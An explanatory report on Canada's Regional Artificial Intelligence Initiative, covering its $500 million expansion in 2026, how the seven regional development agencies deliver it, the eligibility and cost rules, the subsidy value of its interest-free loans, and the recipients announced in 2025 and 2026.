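# Canada's $500 Million Expansion of the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative

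## The program and the agencies that run it

On October 13, 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, announced another $500 million over five years for the Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative (RAII), a federal program that helps businesses adopt AI and helps Canadian AI companies sell their products. This brings the program's total to $700 million, according to FedDev Ontario's *Government of Canada expands support to adopt and commercialize artificial intelligence* (2026).

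The program began in 2024 with $200 million (amounts are in Canadian dollars). The October increase carries out a pledge in *AI for All*, the national AI strategy that the government published in June 2026. Seven regional development agencies (RDAs), federal bodies that each fund economic development in one part of the country, take the applications and fund the projects. A software company in Halifax therefore applies to a different agency than one in Calgary, and application dates and some conditions vary by agency.

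### The seven agencies

The agencies divide the country along provincial and territorial lines, except in Ontario, which has two agencies. The regions in the table come from *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, the program's page at Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department. The target sectors come from ACOA's *Regional Economic Growth through Innovation* (2023), an evaluation that the Atlantic agency coordinated for all seven agencies. The sector lists predate the RAII and describe the agencies' general work.

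| Agency | Region | Target sectors in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Canada Opportunities Agency (ACOA) | New Brunswick, Nova Scotia, Prince Edward Island, Newfoundland and Labrador | Biotechnology, health sciences, oceans, digital and cybersecurity |
| Canada Economic Development for Quebec Regions (CED) | Quebec | Aerospace, aluminum, life sciences, computer systems, mining |
| Federal Economic Development Agency for Southern Ontario (FedDev Ontario) | Southern Ontario | Advanced manufacturing, clean technologies, zero-emission vehicles, life sciences, digital technologies |
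| Federal Economic Development Agency for Northern Ontario (FedNor) | Northern Ontario | Mining, forestry, health sciences, agriculture |
| Prairies Economic Development Canada (PrairiesCan) | Alberta, Saskatchewan, Manitoba | Food and ingredients processing, zero-emission heavy vehicles, clean technology (joint list with PacifiCan) |
| Pacific Economic Development Canada (PacifiCan) | British Columbia | Same list as PrairiesCan |
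| Canadian Northern Economic Development Agency (CanNor) | Yukon, Northwest Territories, Nunavut | Mining, energy, tourism, local food |

The two western agencies share a list because they were a single department, Western Economic Diversification Canada, until August 6, 2021, according to PrairiesCan's *Introduction deck*. Some federal figures still combine the two.

Most of the agencies' business clients are small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which in the RAII usually means businesses with fewer than 500 full-time employees. The agencies also fund non-profit organizations that serve these businesses, such as incubators and accelerators, which help young companies get started and grow.

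Besides funding projects, the agencies help regions in economic downturns, support communities, and gather regional economic intelligence for decision-makers in Ottawa, according to FedNor's *Regional Development Agencies across Canada*. They also give the federal government an existing way to reach smaller firms quickly on a national priority. ISED lists two other current examples. One is a response to trade disruption, much larger than the RAII, for which the government is adding $1.5 billion to the $1.95 billion already announced. The other is a $379.2 million program to bring regional businesses into defence supply chains.

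### Why Canada delivers business support by region

The basic argument for running the program through regional agencies is that the regions have different economies and their businesses lack different things. An AI project at a Nova Scotia ocean-technology company has little in common with one at an Alberta food plant, and officials who know the local industry should be better at judging proposals. In interviews for ACOA's 2023 evaluation, people from less-populated areas also said that being far from markets, expert services and private venture capital held back innovation. If Ottawa ran a single national competition, most of the money might well go to firms in the largest cities, which already have advisers and investors.

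The agencies fund different sorts of business. In Western Canada they have focused on high-growth companies, while other agencies have at times favoured smaller firms. FedDev Ontario's clients are somewhat larger than those elsewhere. The evaluators also cited the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research body of mostly wealthy countries, which considers this "place-based" approach necessary for national economic performance.

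The evaluation's summary reports that everyone consulted considered regional tailoring critical. But 116 of its 143 interviewees worked for the agencies, and most of the other 27 came from organizations that the agencies fund. Both groups have reason to like the arrangement. Their agreement is decent evidence that regional delivery runs smoothly for those involved, but it does little to show that regional delivery works better than a national program, and the evaluation did not compare the two.

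Some interviewees at three of the agencies thought the design sometimes suited larger centres better than rural areas, where a shortage of daycare or housing can hold back a local economy as much as a shortage of capital.

Regional freedom also makes the results hard to add up. ACOA's evaluators warned readers not to compare job figures between agencies because the agencies counted jobs differently. More important for an AI program, the evaluators also found that PrairiesCan and PacifiCan did not use the category "technology adoption" when they sorted their projects by type. Unless that has changed, a national total of projects that helped businesses adopt a technology would leave out four provinces.

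Coordination has long been a concern in regional development. In *Regional Economic Development Agencies in Canada*, the Mowat Centre, a University of Toronto think tank, credited the federal government with decades of experience running dedicated regional agencies but called for a shared framework to direct scarce resources and coordinate the various efforts.

### The larger program around the RAII

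A shared framework of a kind arrived in December 2018, when the agencies introduced Regional Economic Growth through Innovation (REGI). Until then they had offered 22 separate programs among them, and the 2018 federal budget promised to look for ways to simplify the collection. The agencies then moved most of their core funding for innovative projects into REGI, which has the same two streams everywhere:

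- Business Scale-up and Productivity pays for projects inside companies, such as expansion, entry into new markets or the adoption of new technology.
- Regional Innovation Ecosystems pays for the organizations around companies, such as accelerators, incubators and innovation centres.

Between April 2018 and March 2023, the agencies approved $3.06 billion through REGI for 3,681 clients, an average of $612 million a year. The new RAII money averages $100 million a year, about a sixth of that.

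The regional split of REGI money does not follow population or the location of the technology industry. According to ACOA, the two western agencies together received $817 million, Quebec $778 million, Atlantic Canada $730 million, southern Ontario $633 million, northern Ontario $87 million and the three territories $25 million. The four Atlantic provinces received more than southern Ontario, a far more populous region that includes Toronto. A program run through these agencies inherits a tradition of spreading money across regions, which is a different aim from directing it to where AI would raise output the most.

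The RAII falls under REGI. PrairiesCan's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative (RAII) in the Prairie provinces* describes it as part of the national program, and CED labels its own version the same way. The agencies therefore did not need new rules. They already run temporary, targeted programs under REGI's terms and conditions, and agency staff told the 2023 evaluators that those terms are broad enough to let them change priorities quickly.

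The existing aims also needed little change. PrairiesCan's *Business Scale-up and Productivity (BSP) program applicant guide* already includes the commercialization of new technologies and the early adoption of leading-edge ones among the business stream's goals. The RAII applies those goals to AI and gives them a separate budget. Without it, an agency could probably have funded many AI projects through ordinary REGI money, which makes it harder to credit the RAII with the results.

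### Adopting AI and commercializing it

The program's two main purposes are AI adoption and AI commercialization. Adoption is an organization's use of AI in its own operations, while commercialization means bringing an AI product to market and finding customers for it. For example, a cannery adopts AI when it installs a camera system that learns to spot damaged tins and pull them off the line. The company that developed the system commercializes it by selling it to canneries.

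One example of commercialization is A.I VALI, a Toronto company with AI tools for health care. FedDev Ontario's *Twenty businesses and organizations across southern Ontario receive Government of Canada investment* (2025) lists it as a recipient of RAII money to scale up and market those tools.

To support AI adoption, an agency can fund a business directly or pay an intermediary to help many businesses. The Toronto Region Board of Trade's AI Business Catalyst takes the second approach, whichever federal budget its money came from. According to FedDev Ontario's *Government of Canada supports new AI Business Catalyst program* (2025), the agency put $2.4 million into the program so that 75 businesses could get the tools they need to adopt AI. ISED treats support for intermediaries as a third category of RAII funding, "ecosystem enablement", which covers help with commercialization as well as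 adoption.

The program defines adoption more narrowly than most people, who would count a firm that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff. The Quebec terms in the Government of Canada's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative* exclude off-the-shelf software unless the project involves significant customization and integration. They also exclude projects that consist only of training and projects in which AI is not central to the outcome. CED wants to fund projects more like the cannery's camera system, which somebody has to fit to a particular production line.

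The program can advance one of its two purposes without advancing the other. A business that adopts AI may buy the best system from an American supplier, so the public money may raise Canadian productivity without doing much for Canadian AI companies. A Canadian AI company may find most of its customers abroad, which would be a success for commercialization but would not increase AI use in Canada.

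### What kind of money it is

The federal government pays out RAII money as contributions toward a project's costs, under agreements with conditions. A repayable contribution is in effect an interest-free loan, and a non-repayable one is in effect a conditional grant. PrairiesCan's *Government of Canada announces support for artificial intelligence innovation and commercialization* (2026) describes the program's first $200 million as a mixture of both.

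The program generally offers loans to companies and grants to non-profits. In Quebec, an SME can receive repayable support for up to 50% of a project's authorized costs, while a non-profit can receive up to 90%, generally without having to repay it.

CED can advance a Quebec manufacturer up to $200,000 for a $400,000 project, and the company has to find the rest. If the company repays the advance in five equal yearly instalments and a bank would have charged 7% interest (both figures are illustrative), it saves $42,000 in interest over the five years. The subsidy is that saving plus the value of having a lender willing to take a risk that a bank might refuse. A non-profit with the same costs could receive $360,000 and would not normally have to repay it.

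The government will therefore give away less than the headline figure of $700 million. The eventual cost to taxpayers depends on how the agencies divide the money between the two forms of funding and how many borrowing companies fail before repaying.

For projects that demonstrate or commercialize AI, CED also asks for a technology readiness level (TRL) of 6 or higher. The TRL scale measures how close a technology is to market, from 1 (basic research) to 9 (proven in use). Level 6 means roughly that a prototype already works under realistic conditions. A research group with a promising algorithm but no working product is too early for this program and would have to seek research funding instead.

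### Who answers for the program

Solomon holds two posts that bear on the RAII. One is Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, a national role. The other is minister responsible for FedDev Ontario, which is why the southern Ontario agency published the October announcement under Solomon's double title. The other six agencies answer to six other ministers, each of whom also has a larger job. As of June 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Ministers, secretaries of State, and parliamentary secretaries*, they were:

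- Mélanie Joly, the industry minister, for CED in Quebec
- Sean Fraser, the justice minister, for ACOA in Atlantic Canada
- Patty Hajdu, the minister of jobs and families, for FedNor in Northern Ontario
- Eleanor Olszewski, the emergency management minister, for PrairiesCan
- Gregor Robertson, the housing and infrastructure minister, for PacifiCan
- Rebecca Chartrand, the minister of northern and Arctic affairs, for CanNor

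Ministers also held double roles like this before the present cabinet. When the government launched the RAII in October 2024, Harjit Sajjan was the minister responsible for both PacifiCan and emergency preparedness, according to the Government of Canada's *Federal government launches programs to help small and medium sized enterprises* (2024).

Solomon speaks for the program and can announce $500 million for the whole country, but he is the responsible minister for only one of the seven agencies that will lend or grant the money. Questions about the RAII's results in Quebec would go to Joly, and those about British Columbia to Robertson. According to BetaKit's *Mélanie Joly, Evan Solomon to run newly split Industry and Innovation portfolios*, Joly alone was responsible for all the regional agencies from 2019 to 2021.

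## 2024: the first $200 million and the terms on which it was offered

The money for the RAII came from the federal budget of April 16, 2024. Nine days earlier Justin Trudeau, then the prime minister, had announced the budget's AI measures as a package worth $2.4 billion. According to the Prime Minister of Canada (2024), the package had six parts:

| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Computing capacity for AI researchers and companies | $2 billion |
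| AI funding through the regional development agencies (the RAII) | $200 million |
| AI Assist Program for smaller firms that build AI into their products | $100 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | $50 million |
| Training for workers in fields that AI may disrupt | $50 million |
| Office of the AI and Data Commissioner, to enforce a proposed AI law | $5.1 million |

The parts add up to $2.405 billion. In its own list of the budget's AI investments, ISED gives the same amounts for the first five parts. The RAII received about 8% of the package, a tenth of the amount for computing capacity.

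The program in the package most similar to the RAII is AI Assist, which the National Research Council runs for smaller firms that are building generative AI or deep learning into their core products. It supports research, product development and testing. A software company with a nearly finished AI product might qualify for either program. A company still doing research would apply to AI Assist, while a food processor that only wants to use AI developed by others would apply to the RAII.

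### How the agencies divided the money

The table compares each agency's share with the population of its region in the 2021 census.

| Agency | Share | Part of the $200 million | Residents | Per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedDev Ontario (southern Ontario) | Nearly $60 million | 30% | 13.4 million | $4.50 |
| CED (Quebec) | $38.2 million | 19% | 8.5 million | $4.50 |
| PrairiesCan (Alberta, Saskatchewan, Manitoba) | $33.8 million | 17% | 6.7 million | $5.00 |
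| PacifiCan (British Columbia) | $32.2 million | 16% | 5.0 million | $6.40 |
| ACOA (Atlantic Canada) | $15.7 million | 8% | 2.4 million | $6.50 |
| FedNor (Northern Ontario) | $11–14 million (estimate) | 5–7% | 0.86 million | $12–16 |
| CanNor (the three territories) | $4.1 million | 2% | 0.12 million | $35 |

Three agencies announced their shares in October 2024: FedDev Ontario in *Applications are now open for business growth and artificial intelligence projects* (2024), PrairiesCan in *Businesses can now apply to Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2024) and PacifiCan in *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative will support AI innovation and adoption* (2024). The Quebec share is in CED's *Canada Economic Development for Quebec Regions’ 2026–27 Departmental Plan* (2026), the Atlantic share in ACOA's *Minister Solomon announces $8.5M for 40 AI projects* (2026), and the territorial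 share in CanNor's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative (RAII)*.

The Northern Ontario figure is an estimate from yearly amounts. FedNor's *Ministerial Transition Binder 2025* (2025) lists $1.0 million for the RAII in fiscal year 2024–25, and its *Question Period Note* (2025) lists $2.4 million for 2025–26. Another three years at $2.4 million would bring the total to $10.6 million. FedNor also planned to spend $3.4 million a year on all its temporary programs in 2026–27 and 2027–28. If the RAII took all of that, and the same amount in the final year, the total would be $13.6 million. The other six shares leave about $16 million of the $200 million, so either total fits, with a few million dollars left over that may be partly for administration.

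The program had an average of $5.40 for each Canadian, and the amounts per resident were fairly similar across the five larger regions. The territories received $35 per person, but they have only about 118,000 residents, so their total was $4.1 million, less than the largest single contribution that PrairiesCan allows.

Although the RAII runs through the existing regional agencies, its first budget followed population much more closely than their innovation funding usually does. Atlantic Canada received about 24% of the REGI money that the agencies approved from 2018 to 2023, but only 8% of the first RAII money. Southern Ontario's share rose from 21% to 30%.

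It's less clear that the budget matched the distribution of the AI industry. In the Government of Canada announcement of October 2024, the minister for CED said Quebec had more than 750 businesses specializing in AI, and the announcement gave a figure of more than 1,500 innovative AI companies for the whole country. If the two counts use similar definitions, which is far from certain, Quebec had about half of the companies and got a fifth of the money. That would matter for commercialization, but for adoption the number of ordinary businesses in a region is a better guide, and population is a reasonable stand-in for it.

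### Two pillars and two opening dates

Chrystia Freeland, then the finance minister, launched the RAII and AI Assist together on October 22, 2024, six months after the budget. PrairiesCan and FedDev Ontario began taking applications that day. PacifiCan announced its program on October 28 and opened it on November 18.

The agencies sorted projects into two pillars, commercialization and adoption. FedNor's binder lists the problems each pillar was meant to address. Growing AI companies have trouble raising capital, hiring, managing data and dealing with regulation as they turn laboratory prototypes into products. Smaller businesses adopt AI late because they lack the skills, find it hard to fit AI into existing systems, and worry about meeting regulatory and industry standards.

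On the Prairies, commercialization projects could include market studies, customizing an AI product for wider sale, expanding production, and building up a start-up's management and technical staff. Adoption projects could include predictive maintenance, fraud detection or supply-chain planning, as well as collecting and cleaning the data these systems need. In southern Ontario, FedDev Ontario required adoption projects to go beyond "simply purchasing commercial-off-the-shelf AI tools".

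FedDev Ontario stopped accepting applications on December 20, 2024, which gave businesses in southern Ontario 59 days to apply for the largest regional share. PrairiesCan planned to accept applications until December 31, 2028, unless the money ran out first.

A single deadline lets officials compare all the proposals and choose the best ones, but a manufacturer that starts thinking about AI the following spring has missed that round. Continuous intake suits that manufacturer better, but it also favours early applicants, since officials have to decide on this month's proposals without knowing what will arrive next year. PrairiesCan encouraged applicants to come forward as soon as possible. That favours companies that already had an AI project planned, which probably needed the least encouragement.

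### Which businesses could apply

FedDev Ontario had separate rules for the two pillars, while PrairiesCan had one set for both.

| | Southern Ontario, commercialization | Southern Ontario, adoption | Prairies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time employees or equivalent | 1 to 500 | 5 to 500 | At least 1, with a possible preference for businesses under 500 |
| Time in business | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years |
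| Technology readiness level | 6 or higher | No level set | 7 to 9 for commercialization |

FedDev Ontario set stricter requirements for businesses that wanted to use AI than for those that wanted to sell it. This makes some sense, because many AI companies are young, while an adopter needs an established operation in which to install the system. But a minimum of five employees excludes many businesses. As an indication of scale, 47% of small and medium-sized enterprises in Northern Ontario (12,029 of 25,509) have fewer than five employees by FedNor's count, although FedDev Ontario's rule did not apply there.

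The difference in readiness levels also meant that a Toronto start-up at level 6 could apply for help with commercialization, while one in Winnipeg had to reach level 7 first. At level 7, a technology is ready for a demonstration in the setting where customers would use it.

Among commercialization projects, FedDev Ontario could give priority to companies that already had sales, export potential, patent filings, or help from an investor, an accelerator or another government program. Earlier backing is useful evidence that somebody has examined the company, but giving priority to it also steers public money toward companies that have shown they can raise money elsewhere.

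Both agencies attached conditions about responsible AI. In southern Ontario, every applicant needed a plan for cybersecurity and human oversight and, where relevant, for privacy, safety, fairness and accuracy. PrairiesCan told applicants that a strong proposal would show an understanding of current and expected AI regulation, including Bill C-27, which lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

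The agencies differed most over public bodies. CanNor accepted applications from municipal, provincial and territorial governments, including Crown corporations (government-owned companies). PrairiesCan also accepted municipalities, but grouped them with not-for-profit organizations that support AI businesses or help others adopt AI. A Yukon town could therefore propose an AI project of its own, while a Saskatchewan town would have needed a project that helped businesses. CanNor also had a simpler first step. Applicants filled in a short form, which regional officers reviewed before the agency invited some applicants to submit a full application.

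### Which costs counted

The western agencies paid toward costs that were reasonable, essential to the project and "incremental", meaning that the business would not have had them without the project. These were the main categories on the Prairies, according to PrairiesCan:

- Wages and benefits
- Machinery and equipment
- Consultants, subcontractors and technical services
- Protection of intellectual property
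- Technology development and commercial demonstrations
- Promotional material
- Maintenance

PrairiesCan would not pay for land, salary bonuses, dividends, entertainment, lobbying, donations or the refinancing of old debts. It also excluded basic and applied research at readiness levels 1 to 6. The exclusions in British Columbia were much the same.

PacifiCan excluded costs from before a project's official funding start date, while PrairiesCan could cover costs from the 12 months before an application, but not from before April 16, 2024, the day of the budget. A Calgary company that applied to PrairiesCan in May 2025 could therefore have claimed wages it paid in June 2024.

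This helps companies that can't pause a project while they apply, but it fits badly with the rest of the program. If a company spent the money before it applied, the contribution didn't cause that spending unless the company was counting on getting it. The retroactive part of a claim is therefore the most likely to pay for something that would have happened anyway.

### Applying on the Prairies

PrairiesCan took applications in two stages. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, a short form on the project's purpose, activities and budget. They also submitted financial statements for the past two years, interim statements for at least the last six months, and proof that the rest of the project's funding was in place.

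A business could ask PrairiesCan for at most half of the eligible costs, and the other half had to come from non-government sources. The agency was strict about proof. According to PrairiesCan, it accepted bank statements, unused lines of credit, funding agreements, official letters from funders and signed term sheets (an investor's written outline of a deal). It refused:

- Forecasts of future revenue
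- Money that customers still owed
- Commitments to raise equity or get a bank loan later
- Research tax credits that the company expected to receive

Within 30 days, PrairiesCan would invite the best candidates to submit a full application. A company that had heard nothing by then was no longer being considered. Invited companies had to confirm their matching funds again before approval. A business could have only one RAII project per calendar year, each project could last at most three years, and all work had to end by March 31, 2029.

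The proof requirement protects the agency from a common failure, in which a project stops halfway because the other half of the money never arrives. The drawback is that companies with cash in the bank can meet it most easily, and some of them could have paid for a smaller version of the project, or perhaps all of it, themselves. An interest-free loan might still change their decision, since it halves the amount of their own cash at stake during the project. It isn't possible to tell from the application form how often the loan made that difference.

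Tax credits could reduce a company's contribution. PrairiesCan's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative (RAII) program applicant guide* treats federal research credits and similar provincial ones as government assistance, which together with the contribution can't exceed 50% of project costs. If a company with a $600,000 project and a $300,000 contribution earned $80,000 in tax credits on the same work, its total government assistance would be $380,000, and PrairiesCan might cut its contribution to $220,000. The tax agency may also make an adjustment, because it can count the contribution as government assistance even though the company has to repay it.

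In the full application, a business had to forecast its results and later report on them. The compulsory measures included jobs, revenue, exports, new private investment and the number of technologies brought to market. PrairiesCan calculates revenue growth by adding up each year's excess over the starting level. In the guide's example, a firm has revenue of $1 million when it applies and $2 million, $3 million, $4 million and $5 million in the next four years. The firm reports revenue growth of $10 million (1 + 2 + 3 + 4), although its yearly revenue has risen by $4 million. The figure covers the whole firm, including sales unrelated to the AI project, but PrairiesCan collects a separate figure for sales that result from the project.

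The compulsory list has no measure of productivity, although the program is partly meant to raise it. PrairiesCan did want applicants to explain, where relevant, how efficiency savings would help the company grow. But a cannery that used AI to pack the same number of tins in fewer hours of work might report no new jobs or sales, and those results would make its project look like a failure.

### The smallest project the rules allowed

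PrairiesCan contributed $250,000 to $5 million in RAII funding to each business project it supported. Because the contribution could cover no more than half of a project's costs, the smallest eligible project cost $500,000. A company with a $300,000 project was ineligible because it could ask for at most $150,000.

The minimum was twice as high in British Columbia. According to PacifiCan's *Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative in B.C.*, a business could borrow $500,000 to $3 million per project, again up to half of the costs. The smallest project therefore cost $1 million, and the company had to find at least $500,000 from non-government sources, a lot of money for a firm with 15 employees.

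The minimums also limited how many projects each agency could fund. At the minimum contribution, PrairiesCan's $33.8 million would have paid for 135 projects across three provinces, and PacifiCan's $32.2 million would have paid for 64, or ten at $3 million each. Larger projects need less administration per dollar, since a $50,000 file can take an official almost as long as a $500,000 one, and they may be more likely to change how a company works. But a program of this size can't raise a whole province's adoption rate by funding businesses one at a time.

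Other agencies made much smaller contributions. ACOA's *Projects supporting the growth of Atlantic Canada’s artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026) lists $49,500 for Bulletproof Solutions, a Fredericton company, to bring in expertise on integrating AI. That contribution was also non-repayable, so the rule that companies get loans had exceptions. In Northern Ontario, the company Waive received a repayable $67,200 for a tool that fills in medical forms, according to FedNor's *Government of Canada invests close to $600,000 to help commercialize new technology* (2025). Neither project could have met the western minimums.

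Intermediaries can offer even smaller amounts. NORCAT, a non-profit innovation centre in Northern Ontario, uses FedNor money to offer businesses mentoring, workshops and matching funds of up to $20,000, enough to cover half of a $40,000 project, according to NORCAT's *Regional AI Integration Initiative (RAII)*. A small firm in British Columbia would have needed a non-profit to set up something similar, because direct funding there started at $500,000, 25 times NORCAT's maximum.

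### What an interest-free loan is worth

A standard way to measure the subsidy in an interest-free loan is the grant equivalent, the part of the loan that is in effect a gift:

grant equivalent = 1 − (present value of repayments ÷ present value of payments received)

Present value is what future money is worth today. At 8% interest, $1.08 a year from now has a present value of $1, because $1 invested today would grow to $1.08 by then. The grant equivalent is 100% for a grant, which has no repayments, and zero for a loan at the market rate.

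PacifiCan's first-round terms are detailed enough for an example. A company borrows $1 million for a two-year, $2 million project, the maximum of 50%. Repayment begins one year after the project ends and continues monthly for five years. The assumptions are that PacifiCan pays out the money evenly over the two years, that payments fall at the end of each month, and that the company would otherwise have borrowed at 8% a year, or 0.643% a month.

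1. The company receives $41,667 a month for 24 months. The total is $1 million, with a present value of about $924,000.
2. It pays nothing during the third year.
3. It then repays $16,667 a month for 60 months, from month 37 to month 96. At the start of that period the repayments are worth about $827,000. Three more years of discounting (dividing by 1.08³, or 1.26) brings their present value to about $657,000.
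4. The ratio is 657 ÷ 924 = 0.711, and the grant equivalent is 1 − 0.711 = 0.289.

The subsidy is therefore about 29% of the contribution. Since the contribution covers half of the project's cost, the subsidy is about 14% of that cost. The company is roughly as well off as if PacifiCan had given it $289,000 on the same two-year schedule and a bank had lent it the other $711,000 at 8%.

The answer depends heavily on the interest rate.

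| Interest rate on the alternative loan | Grant equivalent, share of contribution | Share of project cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 10% |
| 8% | 29% | 14% |
| 12% | 39% | 20% |
| 15% | 46% | 23% |

For many applicants, 8% is probably too low. PacifiCan required no collateral, so borrowers didn't have to pledge assets that the agency could seize if they failed to repay. A young software firm with few assets might pay 12% or more for an unsecured loan, if it could get one at all. The loan is thus worth most to the companies that private lenders consider riskiest, and very little to an established manufacturer with a good credit line. PacifiCan also takes no equity in the companies it funds, the agency said in Pique Newsmagazine's *B.C. businesses get shot at $32.2 million in federal AI funding*. The government therefore gets back only its $1 million, even if a borrower becomes very successful.

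The federal government borrows at a lower rate than a small company does, so the same loan can cost taxpayers less than it is worth to the company. If the government pays 3% interest, the loan costs it about 12% of the contribution, assuming full repayment, or about 21% if a tenth of the money is never repaid. An interest-free loan worth 29% or 39% of the contribution to the company can therefore be a fairly efficient subsidy, as long as most borrowers survive.

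Not-for-profit organizations got far better terms. PacifiCan could contribute the same $1 million to a $2 million non-commercial project without requiring repayment. The grant equivalent is then 100% of the contribution and 50% of the project's cost, about three and a half times what the company gets. The matching rule was also looser. A company had to raise half of its funding from non-government sources, while a not-for-profit could raise its half from any source except PacifiCan, including the province, so in principle its project could run without private money.

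If PacifiCan lent its entire $32.2 million to companies on the terms in the example, the subsidy would be worth about $9.3 million, and the repayments would go back to the government. If it gave all the money to not-for-profits for non-commercial projects, the subsidy would be the full $32.2 million.

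## 2025 to mid-2026: who received the money and what was reported

FedDev Ontario published its first long list of RAII recipients on December 17, 2025, almost exactly a year after its application deadline. The companies may have learned of their funding earlier, because agencies often sign agreements before they announce them. Announcements from other regions followed in 2026.

The table shows the main awards. The southern Ontario figures come from FedDev Ontario's June 2025 release, its December list and its *Thirteen Greater Toronto Area companies receive funding to advance AI innovation* (2026). The Atlantic figures come from ACOA, the Alberta figures from PrairiesCan's *Backgrounder*, and the Quebec figures from Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Federal government invests in Quebec health-tech firms* (2026).

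| Announced | Region | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26, 2025 | Toronto (one non-profit) | 1 | $2.4 million | $2.4 million |
| December 17, 2025 | Southern Ontario | 20 | $19.1 million | $950,000 |
| March 3, 2026 | Atlantic Canada | 40 | $8.5 million | $210,000 |
| May 19, 2026 | Alberta | 5 | $6.8 million | $1.4 million |
| May 25, 2026 | Greater Toronto Area | 13 | $16.5 million | $1.3 million |
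| July 2026 | Quebec | 63 | $13.5 million | $210,000 |

The table leaves out the support for Manitoba companies that PrairiesCan announced on July 7, 2026, in *Government of Canada backs Manitoba companies using AI* (2026). The Atlantic total includes an unspecified amount from REGI, the agencies' general innovation program, so the RAII's share is less than $8.5 million.

The average award in Quebec and Atlantic Canada was about a fifth of the average in southern Ontario, and would have been below the western agencies' minimums for businesses. The program has therefore made many small awards in the east and fewer, larger ones in Ontario and Alberta.

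### What some of the recipients are doing

DMD Building Systems, which makes structural steel building systems and prefinished exterior walls in the east of Toronto, received $1.7 million. According to FedDev Ontario, the company is buying advanced equipment, adding robotics, and developing an AI application that extracts data from engineering documents in non-standard formats. If customers send specifications in different layouts, the software could save engineers from retyping the numbers. The application is the kind of AI adoption the program is meant to support, a system fitted to one company's work. But the project also includes a good deal of ordinary automation, and the published description doesn't give separate amounts for the two.

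ProteinQure, a Toronto company that uses AI to design drugs, received $1.8 million to commercialize an AI-powered method of delivering drugs to their target in the body. The company already has an AI-designed peptide drug (a short chain of amino acids) in a Phase I trial, the first stage of testing in people. Drug development takes many years, so a good investment in this field could produce little revenue by March 2029, when the first round of the program ends.

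Thorasys, a Quebec company, received a repayable contribution of $500,000. It makes devices that test lung function by sending gentle pressure waves into the airways while the patient breathes normally, a technique called oscillometry. Canadian Healthcare Technology also lists repayable contributions of $300,000 to Lime Health, which automates the collection of patients' reports on their care, and $250,000 to Omnimed, which is developing a shareable electronic medical record.

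The largest award in these lists, $4 million, went to the Vector Institute, one of Canada's three national AI institutes, for a program that helps start-ups improve their data, build models and put finished products into use. The Ontario Brain Institute, a non-profit, received $2 million. According to FedDev Ontario's *Government of Canada fuels AI growth for businesses in southern Ontario* (2025), the institute will use the money to expand an analytics program that gives companies secure AI tools for brain-health products.

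The University of Alberta received $3 million for the Canadian AI Compute Vault, which will give businesses secure access to high-performance computing, with defence and security among the priorities. The project looks more like a small part of the 2024 budget's $2 billion for computing capacity than help for companies adopting AI.

The Alberta list shows which awards are repayable. The four companies on it received $3.8 million in loans, while the university's $3 million was non-repayable. If the subsidy in the loans is about 29% of their face value, as in the earlier example with British Columbia's terms and an 8% interest rate, it comes to about $1.1 million. The university then gets 44% of the announced money but about 73% of the subsidy. FedDev Ontario's two lists give one amount for each recipient without labelling it a loan or a grant, so nobody can make the same calculation for southern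 Ontario from the lists alone.

### Most of the companies sell AI

Few of the larger awards appear to fund AI adoption. The two southern Ontario lists and the Alberta list name 35 companies. Judging by the project descriptions, 34 of them are developing, improving or selling their own AI product. The exception is DMD, which received about 5% of the $33.3 million that went to companies.

The three support organizations on those lists also mainly serve developers. The June 2025 award, for the Toronto Region Board of Trade's AI Business Catalyst, is the only one aimed specifically at adopters. FedDev Ontario expected the Catalyst to reach 75 businesses and 460 participants, which works out to $32,000 per business. The Catalyst and DMD together received $4.1 million, about 9% of the $44.7 million in the southern Ontario and Alberta announcements.

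One possible reason is that FedDev Ontario required adopters to be older and larger than AI companies. AI companies also almost always have a development project under way, and probably have someone who has written a funding proposal, while a furniture maker may have neither. Or the agency may have received plenty of adoption proposals and found them weaker. The number of applications and the success rate in each category would show which explanation is right.

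The balance seems different in Atlantic Canada, where ACOA's 40 projects include AI sales tools for small businesses, automation for rural industries, and training for workers, in sectors such as fish processing and education. The smaller average award fits this, since a fish plant's first AI project usually costs less than a new software platform.

A program that funds companies that sell AI can still increase adoption if their customers are Canadian businesses. B3 Systems, which received $1.5 million, has an analytics platform for manufacturers, and its customers could well include a factory in Windsor. But Future Fertility, which received $555,239, has its egg-assessment technology in more than 300 clinics in over 35 countries, so most of the clinics that adopt its AI are probably abroad.

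The southern Ontario awards are also concentrated around Toronto. Thirteen of the 20 recipients in December were in the Greater Toronto Area, which has about half of southern Ontario's population. The other seven were in Ottawa, Waterloo, Kitchener, Hamilton and Kingston. All 13 recipients in May were in the Toronto area, but FedDev Ontario limited that announcement to the area, so it is weak evidence of the overall pattern.

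### How much of the $200 million the agencies had committed

Federal departments publish their grants and contributions every quarter, and in principle these records should give an exact total. A typical one, CED's *Grants and Contributions*, covers a $150,000 repayable contribution to Intelligence Industrielle, a Montreal company that sells AI software for managing manufacturing equipment. The project runs from January 6, 2026 to June 30, 2027, and its purpose is to increase the company's sales. The only expected result listed is "Quebec businesses are innovative and growing". The record has no sales, jobs or other targets that a reader could later use to judge the project.

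The records also trail the announcements. ProposalForge, a website that republishes federal spending data, listed 43 RAII agreements worth $27.9 million in mid-2026, under four versions of the program's name:

- 25 agreements worth $23.9 million in southern Ontario, on ProposalForge's page for that region
- 12 worth $2.9 million in Quebec, in ProposalForge's *REGI-RAII*
- 4 worth $444,000 in Atlantic Canada, in ProposalForge's *REGI-BSP Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative (RAII)*
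- 2 worth $635,000 in Northern Ontario, to LoopX Innovation and Kinmetrix, on ProposalForge's page for FedNor

The Quebec listing includes Thorasys and Omnimed but has less than a quarter of the money that the government announced in July. The largest amount on the southern Ontario page is the Board of Trade's $2.4 million, so Vector's $4 million was not yet on it. The announcements are also incomplete, since Deep Breathe, a company on the southern Ontario page, is in neither of FedDev Ontario's two lists.

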